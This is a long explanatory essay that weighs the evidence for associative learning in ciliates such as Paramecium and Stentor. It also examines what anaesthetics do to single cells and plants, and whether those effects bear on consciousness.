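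Gelber suspected that the memory was stored in the macronucleus, the larger of the two kinds of nucleus in a ciliate. Sexual reproduction and self-fertilisation both reorganise the nuclei, so she used cells of a single mating type, which could not mate with one another, and small amounts of bacteria to suppress self-fertilisation. She also tracked how often the cells divided.

She then moved to the University of Chicago, where she studied what affected the learning and how long it lasted:

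- *Darkness*: trained cells did not approach the bare wire when she tested them in the dark (1956).
- *Spacing*: cells still responded to the wire three hours after training if the trials had been far apart, but not if they had been close together (1958). Bees and humans also remember better after spaced training.
- *Retention*: in later experiments, the effect lasted up to 12 hours. Gelber argued that this is a long time for an organism that reproduces so quickly.
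- *Reminiscence*: the response sometimes grew for a while after training before it declined.

A chemical trail from leftover bacteria doesn't easily explain the result in darkness, because the trail would still be there in the dark. Gelber proposed that the cells used light to detect the wire. But darkness might also make *Paramecium* swim differently or cling less to any surface. A fair comparison would include trained cells offered a coated wire in the dark, to check whether they could still gather there.

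The parallels with animal memory are suggestive, but a change in the water could also explain them. For example, leftover bacteria could multiply for some hours and then decline as the cells ate them, which might look like reminiscence.

### The dispute over leftover bacteria

In 1957 Donald Jensen, another psychologist who worked with *Paramecium*, offered two explanations that involved no learning. One was that bacteria make *Paramecium* cling to surfaces in general, perhaps by releasing carbon dioxide. When he added bacteria to a culture, more cells attached to the bottom of the slide. But he did not use a wire in this experiment, and Gelber could not reproduce the result. It also isn't clear that the effect would favour her wire, because the wire touched the bottom of the slide and the cells could have clung to the glass instead.

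Jensen's other explanation was that training left bacteria in the water around the wire and the cells came back to eat them. After training, he found many bacteria in samples taken near the wire but not in samples from further away. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the culture between trials and still found the effect. Jensen answered that her stirring was too weak to disperse the bacteria.

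Gelber also objected to how he had measured the bacteria. He had used concentrations several orders of magnitude higher than hers and had put them in distilled water instead of culture fluid. She compared this to measuring how much steak remains in a dish in an empty room, when the real dish has a hungry dog beside it. She also reported that after training, the cells responded more to food on the wire than to food alone, which suggests that the wire itself had some effect.

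Jensen thought the comparison with a dog showed where he and Gelber really disagreed. He considered *Paramecium* more like an earthworm that eats its way blindly through the soil, and thought Gelber was crediting it with senses it did not have. The psychologist Kellogg pointed out in 1958 that the earthworm was a poor comparison, because there was already good evidence that earthworms learn.

Katz and Deterline repeated Gelber's experiment in the same year and found the effect she had reported. As a further test, they stirred the culture vigorously right after the last training trial and put the bare wire back. The response disappeared completely. They concluded that the cells had been responding to a patch of leftover bacteria, which the stirring had dispersed.

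Katz and Deterline's experiment had no control for the stirring. James McConnell, who trained flatworms, remarked in 1966 that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze right after being shaken hard. Katz and Deterline also counted the cells in the area around the wire, whereas Gelber had counted those that clung to it. Even so, most later reviews sided with the critics or left Gelber out.

### Contingency

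The 2021 reinterpretation depends on an idea that the psychologist Robert Rescorla developed in the late 1960s, after this dispute. Animals do not learn just because a signal and a significant event have often occurred together. The event also has to be more likely when the signal is present than when it is absent. The difference is the contingency, which for Gelber's experiment is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{food} \mid \text{wire}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no wire})$$

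Suppose a cell finds food 90% of the time when the wire is present and never when it is absent. The contingency is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, so the wire is a very good sign of food. If leftover bacteria have spread through the water and the cell finds food 80% of the time without the wire, the contingency is only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The cell has met the wire and food together just as often as before, but the wire is now almost useless as a sign of food. An animal would probably learn little or nothing about the wire in these conditions.

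Gelber's own contingency must have been lower than 0.9, because she coated the wire on only every third training trial. Even in clean water it would have been about 0.33, and it would not have taken many leftover bacteria to reduce it to almost zero.

On this view, Jensen's use of so many bacteria could have prevented learning. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* applies the same reasoning to Katz and Deterline's experiment. Vigorous stirring spread food through the culture, so the wire no longer predicted food, and the cells stopped responding to it, as a trained animal might.

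This shows that a learner could have behaved as the stirred cells did, but the explanation has three difficulties. First, it requires leftover bacteria, which the critics had said were present. If there were enough near the wire to feed cells throughout the drop after stirring, there may also have been enough to attract the cells beforehand. Second, Rescorla's animals received the extra events during training, whereas Katz and Deterline stirred once, after training, and the response disappeared immediately, so the cells would have had to unlearn it very quickly. Third, Gelber also stirred between trials and her cells still learned, so her gentler stirring must have disrupted the contingency much less than Katz and Deterline's did.

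The review's conclusion that Gelber's experiments "convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning" seems too strong. The objections were weaker than the critics believed, but leftover bacteria explain the stirring result at least as well as contingency does. Moving trained cells into fresh fluid with a new wire would help to decide between these explanations. The cells should still gather at the wire if they had learned about it, but not if they had only been following bacteria.

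### Vibration and shock

Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, avoided the problem of leftover food by using electric shock. They drew single cells of *Paramecium caudatum* into glass tubes 10 millimetres long, with an electrode at each end, and fixed the tubes to a loudspeaker. In a typical trial, the speaker vibrated for four seconds, and a shock accompanied the last two. The shock reliably made cells jerk backwards and spin, which untrained cells rarely did in response to vibration alone. The researchers counted a conditioned response if the cell jerked or spun in the first two seconds, before the shock began.

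They then calculated a learning score for each cell. They weighted the ten trials −9, −7, −5, and so on up to 9, added the weights of the trials on which the cell responded, and divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, about 18.2. A cell that responded on every trial would score zero. One that responded on only the last five would score 25/18.2, or 1.38, and one that responded on only the first five would score −1.38. The score therefore measures whether a cell's responses increased over the trials, regardless of how often it responded overall.

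| Treatment | Cells | Mean learning score |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration paired with shock | 10 | 0.70 |
| Vibration and shock at separate times | 10 | −0.11 |
| Separate times, then paired | 10 | −0.02, then 0.39 |
| Paired, then vibration alone, then paired again | 10 | 0.60, then −0.77, then 0.58 |
| Two vibrations of different frequency, only one paired with shock | 20 | 0.36 for the paired one, about 0 for the other |

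Cells that received vibrations and shocks at separate times did not start responding to the vibration. They also did not become more active in the two seconds before an unannounced shock, as they might have if the shocks had sensitised them. When the vibration came without the shock, trained cells gradually stopped responding to it. They responded again when the pairing resumed, so the decline was not just exhaustion.

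Rescorla had pointed out a flaw in this kind of control. If vibration and shock never coincide, the vibration predicts safety, and an organism that learned this might respond less, which would make the paired group look better by comparison. He proposed a "truly random" control, in which the two stimuli occur independently and sometimes coincide by chance. The contingency is then zero, so the vibration predicts neither shock nor safety.

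Hennessey and colleagues tested 30 cells for Pavlovian conditioning. For the 15 control cells, two separate tapes timed the vibrations and the shocks, at intervals of 8 to 32 seconds. The other 15 received the same number of each, always paired. The paired cells responded far more often in the first two seconds of vibration, and continued to do so over ten further trials without shock. Both groups received the same number of shocks in the same kind of tube, so neither a general increase in responsiveness nor a change in the water easily explains the difference.

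The evidence for memory lasting a day is weaker because it comes from few cells. Ten trained cells left alone for 24 hours did better early in a second session than they had in the first. To test whether storage alone had made the cells more reactive, the team compared five trained cells with five that had been stored untrained, and the trained cells did significantly better.

The cells' apparent ability to tell two vibrations apart is also open to question, because the two frequencies alternated and the shock came on every odd-numbered trial. The frequency paired with shock always came 40 seconds after the previous shock, and the other came 20 seconds after it. If a shock makes a cell less responsive for about half a minute, the cell would respond more to the paired frequency without distinguishing the two. The team considered whether the cells had learned the alternation and thought it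 unlikely, because cells in the unpaired control had not learned to treat vibration as safe, but a temporary after-effect of shock would not require learning.

Observers judged by eye whether a cell had jerked or spun. A second scoring from videotape agreed with the first, but the paper describes no step to conceal which group a cell belonged to. In the first experiment, learning scores were highest at 400 and 500 hertz, where the movements were smaller and harder to see. Responses at 300 hertz were clear, but their increase was not statistically significant. The team used 350 hertz in most of the later experiments as a compromise.

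Hennessey and colleagues acknowledged some doubt but thought the burden of proof had shifted to the sceptics. Their study is the strongest single piece of evidence for conditioning in a ciliate. However, Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* notes that other experiments with shock or heat failed to condition ciliates, and *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* cites no replication of their study by another laboratory.

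### Light, tubes and amoebae

In 2006 Armus and colleagues reported another kind of conditioning in *P. caudatum*. They paired light with a cathode, the negative electrode in an electric circuit, which attracts *Paramecium*. The cells learned to associate the light with the cathode's location. This result would be important if it held up, because it involves a different signal and an attractive event instead of a harmful one. But Grabowski's worry about the water applies here too, since a current can change the water's chemistry near an electrode, and a cell that returned to the same place might be responding to that change.

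Much older experiments studied escape from narrow tubes. Smith in 1908 and Day and Bentley in 1911 drew *Paramecium* into a tube so thin that it had trouble turning round, and found that it reversed direction more quickly with practice. French used a wider tube in 1940, and his cells got faster at escaping by swimming down and out. If touching the walls is unpleasant or harmful, the cell may have associated certain movements with relief. This would be instrumental learning, in which an organism learns from the consequences of its own actions, rather than Pavlovian conditioning.

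Hennessey and colleagues had studied tube escape before their 1979 study. They found that the improvement did not depend on the width of the tube, the interval between trials, or the temperature or acidity of the water, and that it lasted at least two and a half hours. In one version, they recaptured a cell depending on how active it was in the open drop, and these cells swam more slowly in the drop while getting faster at escaping from the tube. They remark that this looks very like instrumental learning, but that the relevant stimuli are hard to identify, so they turned to vibration and shock.

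Hinkle and Wood found a simpler explanation in 1994. They put *Stentor* in vertical tubes, sometimes with the exit at the top. Over repeated trials the cells swam downwards more often, even when the exit was at the top. So the trials seem to have increased a general tendency to swim down, which looked like learning only when the exit was at the bottom. This fits with *Stentor* improving only in vertical tubes. Hinkle and Wood did not test *Paramecium*, but French's cells had also escaped downwards, so his result is open to the same doubt.

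Money (2026), in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*, describes evidence that conditioned amoebae find food by responding to its location within an electric field, and compares this to Pavlov's work with dogs. But electric fields also steer many cells without any training, a response Loeb listed among his tropisms as galvanotropism. An amoeba that moves differently in a field after being fed in one might have learned where food lies, or feeding and electricity might have changed how it responds to fields in general. A control group given the same food and the same field at separate times would distinguish the two explanations.

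Scientific American also describes a 2008 experiment with the slime mould *Physarum*, which slows down in cold, dry air. After three puffs of such air at regular intervals, it slowed down again when the next puff was due, though none came. This is a kind of anticipation, but not an association between a signal and an event, because the only cue was time. The puffs could have started an internal rhythm that caused the later slowing.

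It is not obvious how far experiments designed for animals can be applied to cells. For instance, it is far from clear what a *Paramecium* can detect of a wire, and so what signal Gelber's cells were supposed to have learned. McGivernLab's *Events*, which includes the programme of a November 2026 workshop in Edinburgh, calls the broader question unresolved and gives *Stentor coeruleus* and *Amoeba proteus* as examples.

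### A weak tap before a strong one

In 2026 Gershman's group at Harvard reported the first evidence of conditioning in *Stentor coeruleus* in a bioRxiv preprint. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes the experiment. The researchers let a few dozen cells settle in dishes for several hours, then gave them a weak tap, which made only a modest proportion contract, followed one second later by a strong tap. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds, which gave contracted cells time to extend again.

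Over roughly the first ten trials, the cells came to contract at the weak tap, but this response gradually faded with further trials. Gershman told Refractor that he was surprised, because there was no earlier evidence of associative learning in *Stentor* and the evidence from other single-celled organisms was controversial. He took the result to suggest that individual cells can carry out "non-trivial learning algorithms".

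The early increase is striking because *Stentor* normally habituates to weak taps, so its response should have declined. The cells may have learned that a weak tap predicts a strong one, which would be conditioning, or the strong taps may have made them more responsive to any tap, which would be sensitisation. For example, calcium that entered the cell during a strong contraction might not have cleared completely before the next trial.

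The later fall is compatible with associative learning, but also with sensitisation combined with habituation, which predicts a rise and then a fall. If the cells did learn the association, the fall needs a further explanation, because conditioned responses usually last as long as the signal keeps predicting the event. Habituation to the weak tap might eventually have outweighed the learned association, or the strong tap might have had less effect after repetition.

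A simple model shows how contractions can become more frequent and then less frequent without associative learning. Suppose that a fresh cell contracts at 20% of weak taps, and that each strong tap closes half of the remaining gap between this figure and 70%. Suppose also that habituation divides the result by 1 on the first trial, 1.1 on the second, 1.2 on the third, and so on. The probability of contracting rises from 20% on the first trial to 41% on the second and 49% on the fourth, then falls to 37% by the tenth and 24% by the twentieth. The model doesn't link the weak tap to the strong one, so the strong taps would have the same effect if they came at unrelated times.

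The decisive comparison is therefore with cells that receive equal numbers of weak and strong taps, but unpaired. If their response to the weak tap also rises, the result is probably sensitisation. If it doesn't, conditioning becomes much more likely. Refractor mentions no such group, so its account doesn't rule out sensitisation. Delivering the strong tap just before the weak one would also help, because the strong tap should still sensitise the cell, but the weak tap would no longer predict it.

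### A warning from flatworms

Planarians are flatworms with 10,000 to 12,000 neurons in their brains. Psychologists once thought they had shown beyond reasonable doubt that these worms could be conditioned, and more than fifty papers between 1959 and 1971 reported success. One review counted 36 demonstrations of conditioning with light and shock, against seven published failures.

In *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026) tried to repeat the best-controlled of the old experiments, by Allan Jacobson and colleagues. Over two days, twelve worms received 125 trials of a three-second light with a shock in its last second. Twelve others received lights and shocks separately. In Jacobson's experiment, the trained worms had made about 1.4 more contractions in each successive block of 25 trials. In the new experiment, their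 contractions did not increase over the trials, and if anything decreased slightly. Kelso and colleagues also failed to condition worms with a newer training method, with ultraviolet light in place of the original light or shock, and when they used worms from several different places.

The team also measured how often two people agreed about whether a worm had contracted. The two scorers gave the same answer on 92% of trials, but on nearly all of these neither had seen a contraction. On trials where at least one of them had seen a contraction, they agreed only 22% of the time. The old experiments all relied on human scorers, and much of the original footage has disappeared.

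This matters for *Paramecium* because Hennessey and colleagues also scored movements by eye, and high overall agreement could hide disagreement about the responses that count. But a shock made *Paramecium* jerk and spin in a recognisable way, and the researchers looked for the same movement in response to the vibration. Two people scoring the flatworms agreed on 87% of clips when looking for contractions during the shock itself, so scoring by eye can work when the response is obvious.

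So even a run of positive papers from several laboratories may not hold up. Kelso and colleagues suspect that researchers were more likely to publish successes, but they don't think this explains everything, and they can't account for the contrast with their own results. They don't conclude that planarians can't learn, because the worms may be bad at connecting light with shock and might do better with stimuli that matter to them in the wild. Results have also been inconsistent in *C. elegans*, which can certainly learn. In *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, Tasnim, Liu and Jose (2025) exposed worms to the odour of butanone while starving them, and the worms' later reactions ranged from strong avoidance to increased attraction.

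A worm with a brain can fail a standard learning test, so failed experiments are also weak evidence that ciliates cannot learn. A *Paramecium* that does not associate heat with a signal may still be able to learn something else.

Gershman's publication of the planarian failure also carries some weight, because he had defended Gelber and his group reported conditioning in *Stentor*. According to the 2021 review, people on both sides of the old debate tended to interpret the evidence to fit what they already believed. In The Scientist, Gershman says the idea of learning in single cells "still doesn't go down well" with some *Paramecium* biologists.

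### How good the evidence is

Some of the behaviour is well established, but its cause is still disputed. After Gelber's training, cells gather at a bare wire. Even Katz and Deterline, who doubted that the cells had learned, obtained this result. Several researchers have also found that ciliates leave a tube faster with practice.

*Paramecium caudatum* can probably learn that a vibration predicts a shock. The 1979 study had the right controls, and its main result does not depend on its doubtful findings about pitch and day-long memory. But the study is nearly fifty years old and comes from one laboratory. Bach's *Associative Learning Benchmarks* grades findings about associative learning from AA to C. A C is for effects that researchers have credibly shown several times, but only within one laboratory, only under very specific conditions, or alongside a considerable number of failures. Conditioning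 in ciliates would get a C at best. Someone could improve the evidence fairly cheaply by repeating the experiment with more cells and using software to score the movements.

The idea that a single cell could associate two events is less surprising now than it was in Gelber's day, which also makes conditioning in *Paramecium* more plausible. A 2014 study of ferrets suggested that individual neurons in the cerebellum can learn the interval between a signal and a stimulus that causes a blink, apparently through a mechanism inside the cell. But these neurons receive the two signals through specialised inputs, and no one knows how *Paramecium* would connect a vibration with a shock.

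The other claims remain unproven. Gelber's interpretation of her wire experiment may well be right, but nobody has ruled out leftover bacteria as the explanation. The amoeba and cathode results need controls for the effects of the electric field and current, and a general tendency to swim downwards may explain tube escape. The *Stentor* result is the most promising, because the taps leave no food or chemical trail and the apparatus can repeat them exactly. If an unpaired group shows no rise, the evidence for conditioning in *Stentor* will be stronger than any reported for *Paramecium* since 1952.

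## What anaesthetics do to organisms without synapses

In 1878 the French physiologist Claude Bernard, in *Leçons sur les phénomènes de la vie*, argued that ether and chloroform act on everything that lives, not only on animals that can feel pain. Kelz and Mashour (2019), in *The Biology of General Anesthesia from Paramecium to Primate*, attribute to him the maxim "what is alive must sense and can be anesthetized, the rest is dead." Bernard put a sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, under a glass dome with an ether-soaked sponge. The plant, which normally folds its leaves when touched, stopped doing so but recovered when he took the ether away. Cress seeds did not germinate in ether vapour but began to about a day after he removed it. Anaesthetised water plants stopped giving off oxygen but went on respiring.

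Bernard thought that anaesthetics suspend irritability, his term for the capacity of living matter to react in its own way to an outside stimulus. A muscle fibre reacts by contracting, a gland cell by secreting and a cilium by bending. He wrote that a surgical patient loses consciousness first because the nerve centres are the most delicate tissue, and that the muscles and glands go on working. If the drug stopped every tissue at once, the patient would die. Bernard placed conscious sensation in the nerve centres, so in his terms an etherised plant had lost its irritability, which is not the same as losing consciousness.

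### Doses and effects in single cells

*Paramecium* reacts to anaesthetics at roughly the concentrations that doctors use. Researchers dissolved isoflurane, sevoflurane, enflurane and ether in the cells' water at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the clinical EC50, the concentration that works in half of patients. The cells first swam faster, then slowed, and in some cases stopped. The anaesthetics also weakened the cells' attraction to chemicals, which the researchers measured in a T-shaped maze. Higher concentrations had larger effects.

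The change in swimming may explain part of the maze result, which looks like a loss of chemical sensing. *Paramecium* gathers near attractive chemicals largely by adjusting its speed and how often it turns, so a drug that interferes with its cilia could disrupt its choice of arm even if its chemical receptors still worked.

The early burst of speed resembles the excitement that some patients show as they lose consciousness. It may have a simple electrical cause, because anaesthetics open certain potassium channels in animals, and in *Paramecium* an outflow of potassium makes the cilia beat faster.

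Better measurements of dose come from another ciliate, *Tetrahymena pyriformis*. In *The Effect of Inhalational Anaesthetics on the Swimming Velocity of Tetrahymena Pyriformis*, Nunn, Sturrock and colleagues (1974) hung drops containing 50 to 200 cells in a small chamber, passed anaesthetic vapour through it, and filmed the cells to measure how far 20 of them swam in a second. All six drugs slowed the cells quickly and reversibly, with no early burst of speed. For five of the drugs, the concentration that halved swimming speed was of the same order as the one that anaesthetises mammals. The sixth, cyclopropane, had to be four times as strong. At about ten times the human dose, halothane made the cells shed their cilia, which grew back within four hours of its removal.

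These comparisons with clinical doses are rough. Halving a ciliate's swimming speed may not be equivalent to keeping a mammal still during surgery. Nunn and colleagues also worked at 18 to 22 °C, and anaesthetic gases dissolve better at lower temperatures, so the same concentration of vapour would produce a higher concentration of the drug in *Tetrahymena* than in a warmer human body.

*The effect of inhalational anaesthetics on the microtubular system in Actinosphaerium nucleofilum* (Allison, Hulands and colleagues, 1970) describes tests on a single-celled organism whose long, thin arms are held stiff by microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that also run through cilia. Six anaesthetics made the arms collapse reversibly and the microtubules disassemble, at concentrations proportional to those that anaesthetise humans. But when Nunn and colleagues examined *Tetrahymena* under an electron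 microscope, the microtubules were unchanged at doses of halothane that had stopped the cilia beating, so damage to microtubules can't be the general explanation for how anaesthetics affect ciliates.

Some general anaesthetics work on a narrower range of organisms. *Evidence that sensitivity to steroid anesthetics appears late in evolution* (Oliver, Deamer and Akeson, 1991) compared several drugs in 21 aquatic species from seven phyla, counting an organism as anaesthetised if it stopped righting itself and trying to escape. Ether and simple alcohols worked on all 21 species, but the steroid pregnanolone worked only on chordates, the phylum that includes the vertebrates. Bernard's claim is much more plausible for inhaled anaesthetics like ether than for general anaesthetics as a whole. According to Kelz and Mashour, the inhaled drugs disrupt bacteria, yeast, plants and animals at concentrations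 within about a tenfold range.

### The search for a target

Inhaled anaesthetics have little in common chemically. Xenon is a single atom, nitrous oxide is a molecule of three atoms, and ether is an organic solvent. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that an anaesthetic's strength depends on how well it dissolves in fat. If *P* is the pressure of vapour needed to anaesthetise an animal and λ is the drug's solubility in oil, then approximately

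$$P \times \lambda = \text{constant}$$

An anaesthetic that is ten times as soluble in oil works at about a tenth of the pressure, so every anaesthetic reaches about the same concentration in fatty material at its lowest effective dose. This correlation holds across a millionfold range of potency.

For most of the twentieth century, biologists took this to mean that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of neurons. Since every cell has a membrane, this would also explain why the drugs affect so many organisms. But some anaesthetics come in mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well in fat but differ in strength, which is hard to explain if only solubility in fat matters.

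Researchers also found that anaesthetics inhibit luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, in a cell-free preparation. Drugs that are more potent in animals inhibit the enzyme more strongly, over the same millionfold range. So the Meyer–Overton correlation does not show that the drugs act on a membrane. They could act on greasy pockets inside proteins. The 2023 review *The cellular mechanisms associated with the anesthetic and neuroprotective properties of xenon* reports that the protein hypothesis has replaced the lipid one, though some researchers still think that membranes play a part.

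The correlation was weaker for slowed swimming in *Tetrahymena* than for anaesthesia in mammals. This suggests that the drugs may slow this ciliate and anaesthetise mammals through partly different targets.

Much of the evidence about which proteins anaesthetics act on comes from animals with altered genes. Many anaesthetics strengthen the effect of GABA, which inhibits neurons, by acting on a channel called the GABA-A receptor. Mutations in this receptor make mice less sensitive to several anaesthetics, but the mutations that Kelz and Mashour review did not change the potency of the inhaled drugs. Mice without a potassium channel called TREK-1 are substantially resistant to five inhaled anaesthetics. Anaesthetics also affect calcium channels, sodium channels, the machinery that releases neurotransmitters, and the cytoskeleton, which is a cell's internal scaffolding.

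Complex I, the first enzyme in the chain that mitochondria use to extract energy from food, looks like a good candidate for an anaesthetic target shared by many organisms. Worms with a mutation that impairs it are anaesthetised by doses 25 to 80% lower than normal. People with complex I disorders are also unusually sensitive to anaesthetics, whereas people with defects elsewhere in the chain are not.

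However, complex I probably does not explain why *Tetrahymena* slows down. Halothane reduced the cells' oxygen consumption in step with their speed, as it would if the drug were depriving them of energy. But Nunn and colleagues had found that the cells swim at normal speed in nitrogen for at least 20 minutes, and each exposure to anaesthetic lasted only about 15 minutes. *Tetrahymena* can apparently swim for that long with little help from its mitochondria.

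No mutation has made an animal completely resistant to inhaled anaesthetics. *High-throughput assessment of the behavioral responses to toxic organic solvents* (2025) reports that mutations in two genes make the worm *C. elegans* hypersensitive to some of these drugs but leave it normal or resistant to others. If all the drugs acted at one site, a mutation should shift the worm's sensitivity to all of them in the same direction.

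*Towards a comprehensive understanding of anesthetic mechanisms of action* (Hemmings, Riegelhaupt and colleagues, 2019) reports that 10 to 15% of the proteins researchers can detect bind anaesthetics. That is more than 300 proteins, and the true number may be ten times higher. Many of these interactions may have no effect on the cell. Genetic evidence is also limited, because a mutation can change an animal's sensitivity to a drug even if the drug never binds the altered protein. For example, a mutation that leaves a worm short of energy may make it easier to anaesthetise.

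A minority still argue that anaesthetics have one main target, and *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) connects this idea with microtubules.

### Why so many organisms are sensitive

In 2008 the anaesthesia researcher James Sonner proposed that sensitivity to inhaled anaesthetics arose in a single-celled ancestor and that natural selection preserved it. Selection could have favoured a response to some natural substance that anaesthetics happen to imitate, rather than anaesthesia itself, which leaves an organism unable to sense danger or move away from it. *The "TASK" of Breathing* (2025) speculates along these lines about potassium channels. Anaesthetics open some of these channels and close others, and a natural substance that acted on both kinds might help to keep a cell's activity in balance.

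Sonner's group and the Pasteur Institute looked for sensitivity to anaesthetics in a very old lineage. In *Anesthetic sensitivity of the Gloeobacter violaceus proton-gated ion channel* (2009), Weng, Yang and colleagues put a bacterial relative of the GABA-A receptor into frog eggs and measured the current through it. Nine anaesthetics altered the channel's activity. In a press release on Newswise, Sonner said the findings support the conjecture that the response to inhaled anaesthetics arose in organisms without nervous systems.

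The findings support that part of the hypothesis, although the experiment tested a channel in a frog egg, not the behaviour of a bacterium. They don't show that natural selection preserved the sensitivity. A later discovery about the same channel is more suggestive. Hemmings and colleagues describe a cavity in the open channel that normally contains a lipid molecule, which the anaesthetic propofol displaces. The lipid may naturally regulate the channel, and if so, it is the kind of substance that Sonner's hypothesis requires.

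The rival explanation is that sensitivity to anaesthetics is a side effect of how proteins work. A protein has to change shape to do its job, so its interior can't be packed too tightly. Small greasy molecules can lodge in the gaps and make the protein stiffer. *Volatile Anesthetic Binding to Proteins Is Influenced by Solvent and Aliphatic Residues* (Streiff and Jones, 2008) identifies features shared by the anaesthetic-binding pockets of three unrelated proteins: luciferase, a protein that carries fats in the blood, and one that stores iron. Pockets of this kind were also unusually common in the structures of other proteins known to bind anaesthetics.

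The pocket explanation better accounts for how many proteins bind these drugs, since it is hard to see why selection would have made an iron-storage protein sensitive to ether. Sonner could still be right about particular ion channels. Neither explanation requires the first organisms sensitive to anaesthetics to have been conscious.

### Anaesthesia as disconnection

Surgeons want an anaesthetic to produce unconsciousness, amnesia, pain relief and immobility. Kelz and Mashour propose a broader definition that applies to any organism. On their view, anaesthesia is disconnection from the environment, both in what the organism senses and in what it does. *Paramecium* meets this definition because anaesthetics weaken its chemical responses and its swimming.

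The definition is useful for comparing species because researchers can measure sensing and movement in all of them. But for the same reason, someone can agree that *Paramecium* is anaesthetised in this sense without taking a view on whether it is conscious.

Kelz and Mashour also propose a common mechanism, in which anaesthetics act on different molecules in different organisms but always reduce the exchange of information between parts of a network. They describe this change with two measures from network theory, efficiency and modularity. A network is efficient when a signal can get from any part to any other in a few steps, and modular when it divides into clusters with many links inside them and few between them. If two groups of neurons had ten links between them and an anaesthetic blocked nine, each group could remain active, but the network would be less efficient and more modular.

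Brains seem to change in this way under anaesthesia. In *C. elegans*, isoflurane desynchronised the neurons and reduced the information they shared, although individual neurons stayed active. In fruit flies, it suppressed signals from the central brain to lower areas but not signals in the other direction. Both animals have neurons, however, and Kelz and Mashour offer no comparable measurements from single-celled organisms.

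The cytoskeleton has been suggested as a possible network inside the cell. An electrical network is unlikely in *Paramecium*, which has no separate electrical compartments for a drug to disconnect. A chemical or mechanical network is possible, but someone would have to identify its parts and show that they communicate less under anaesthesia. For now it is simpler to suppose that the drugs interfere with the channels or motor proteins that control the cilia.

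### From lost responses to lost experience

The argument from anaesthesia to conscious cells runs as follows:

1. Anaesthetics remove consciousness in humans.
2. Anaesthetics suppress responses in single cells.
3. Therefore, anaesthetics remove consciousness in single cells.

The first premise is true in most cases, but people can be unresponsive and still conscious. Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020), in *Anesthetics and plants*, note that some anaesthetised patients have dream-like experiences cut off from their surroundings, and others remain partly aware of what is happening around them. Curare, which Bernard also studied, paralyses the muscles but leaves a person awake.

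Even in mammals, inhaled anaesthetics prevent movement by acting on the spinal cord, not by removing consciousness. *Phosphoproteome Profiling of SH-SY5y Neuroblastoma Cells Treated with Anesthetics* (2016) cites experiments on rats and goats in which the drugs still prevented movement when the higher brain no longer controlled the body. Anaesthetics also affect memory separately from consciousness. Memory fails at much lower doses, and mice that lack one type of GABA-A receptor resist this amnesia but lose consciousness as usual.

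The second premise is also true, at least for the ciliates and drugs that researchers have tested. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the two premises use "anaesthetised" in different senses. In the first it means that a person has stopped having experiences, and in the second that a cell has stopped reacting. A drug can remove consciousness only from a cell that had it, so the conclusion depends on assuming that the cell was conscious beforehand.

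Luciferase is a counterexample to one premise that a defender could add to close the gap, namely that whatever these drugs suppress was conscious. Anaesthetics dim the light this enzyme produces in a test tube, in proportion to their strength in animals, and almost nobody thinks the enzyme is conscious.

The defender might reply that luciferase is not alive and does not sense anything, and so restrict the premise to living organisms that respond to stimuli. This excludes the enzyme, but the anaesthetics then add very little to the argument. If being alive and responsive makes a cell conscious, *Paramecium* would count as conscious even without the evidence from ether.

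Anaesthetics also slow the cilia on the cells that line human airways. Doctors have long known this and regard it as a side effect. The patient's loss of consciousness depends on what happens in the brain, and an anaesthetist can't judge it from the cilia. It is hard to see why slower cilia should be evidence of lost experience in *Tetrahymena* if they are not evidence of it in humans.

Sensitivity to anaesthetics would be a weak marker of consciousness if anaesthetics suppressed activity in non-conscious organisms almost as often as in conscious ones. For example, if they did so in 98% of non-conscious organisms and 99% of conscious ones, finding that they suppress activity in *Paramecium* would multiply the odds that it is conscious by only about 1.01.

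We can estimate the second figure even if, as some people believe, every cell is conscious and there are no non-conscious organisms to test. Given what anaesthetics do to isolated enzymes and channels, they would almost certainly disable a cell that had no experiences too. We should therefore expect anaesthetised *Paramecium* to stop swimming whether or not it is conscious.

A more informative experiment would test whether anaesthetics have separate effects at different doses, as they do in mammals. For instance, a low dose might stop *Stentor* from habituating but leave it able to contract normally. That would resemble amnesia much more closely than slower swimming resembles unconsciousness, though it would still be a finding about memory, not experience.

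### The dispute over plants

Biologists have argued about this inference mostly in connection with plants, which have no synapses in the animal sense either. In *Anesthetics, Anesthesia and Plants*, Yokawa, Kagenishi and Baluška describe experiments in which anaesthetised Venus flytraps stopped producing action potentials, so their traps stayed open when something touched the trigger hairs. Pea tendrils stopped moving and stayed curled. These effects wore off quickly once the drug was gone. Yokawa and colleagues concluded that anaesthetics may have the same cellular targets in plants and animals, and recommended plants for studying how anaesthesia works in people.

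*Mimosa* gives better evidence for the loss of sensing than the ciliates do, in one respect. Bernard's student Paul Bert noticed that plants that no longer reacted to touch still raised and lowered their leaves in their usual daily rhythm, so the drug had removed their response to touch without removing their ability to move.

In the journal *Protoplasma*, Draguhn and colleagues argued against treating such results as evidence of plant consciousness, and František Baluška and Ken Yokawa replied. The disputed argument, which Nick (2021) summarises in *Sensitive or sentient*, is that plants' responses to damage correspond to pain because anaesthetics suppress them, just as they suppress human responses to damage, including pain.

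Draguhn and colleagues distinguish the effects of anaesthetics on living matter in general from their effects on nervous systems. Plants depend on ion channels, microtubules and mitochondria, so a drug that interferes with all three would shut down their cells without any neuron-like process. Draguhn and colleagues compare inferring consciousness from this effect to giving a plant an antidepressant and concluding from its reaction that it had been depressed, which nobody would do.

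Baluška and Yokawa replied that the resemblance to neurons goes further than this. Some plants have action potentials, for example, and glutamate and GABA have opposite effects on membrane voltage in plants, as they do in animals. They think that plants have something that acts like a nervous system, though they do not claim that it is one. Draguhn and colleagues had already questioned part of this comparison, because the plant GABA receptor is not related to the animal one by descent, so anaesthetics may not bind to it at all.

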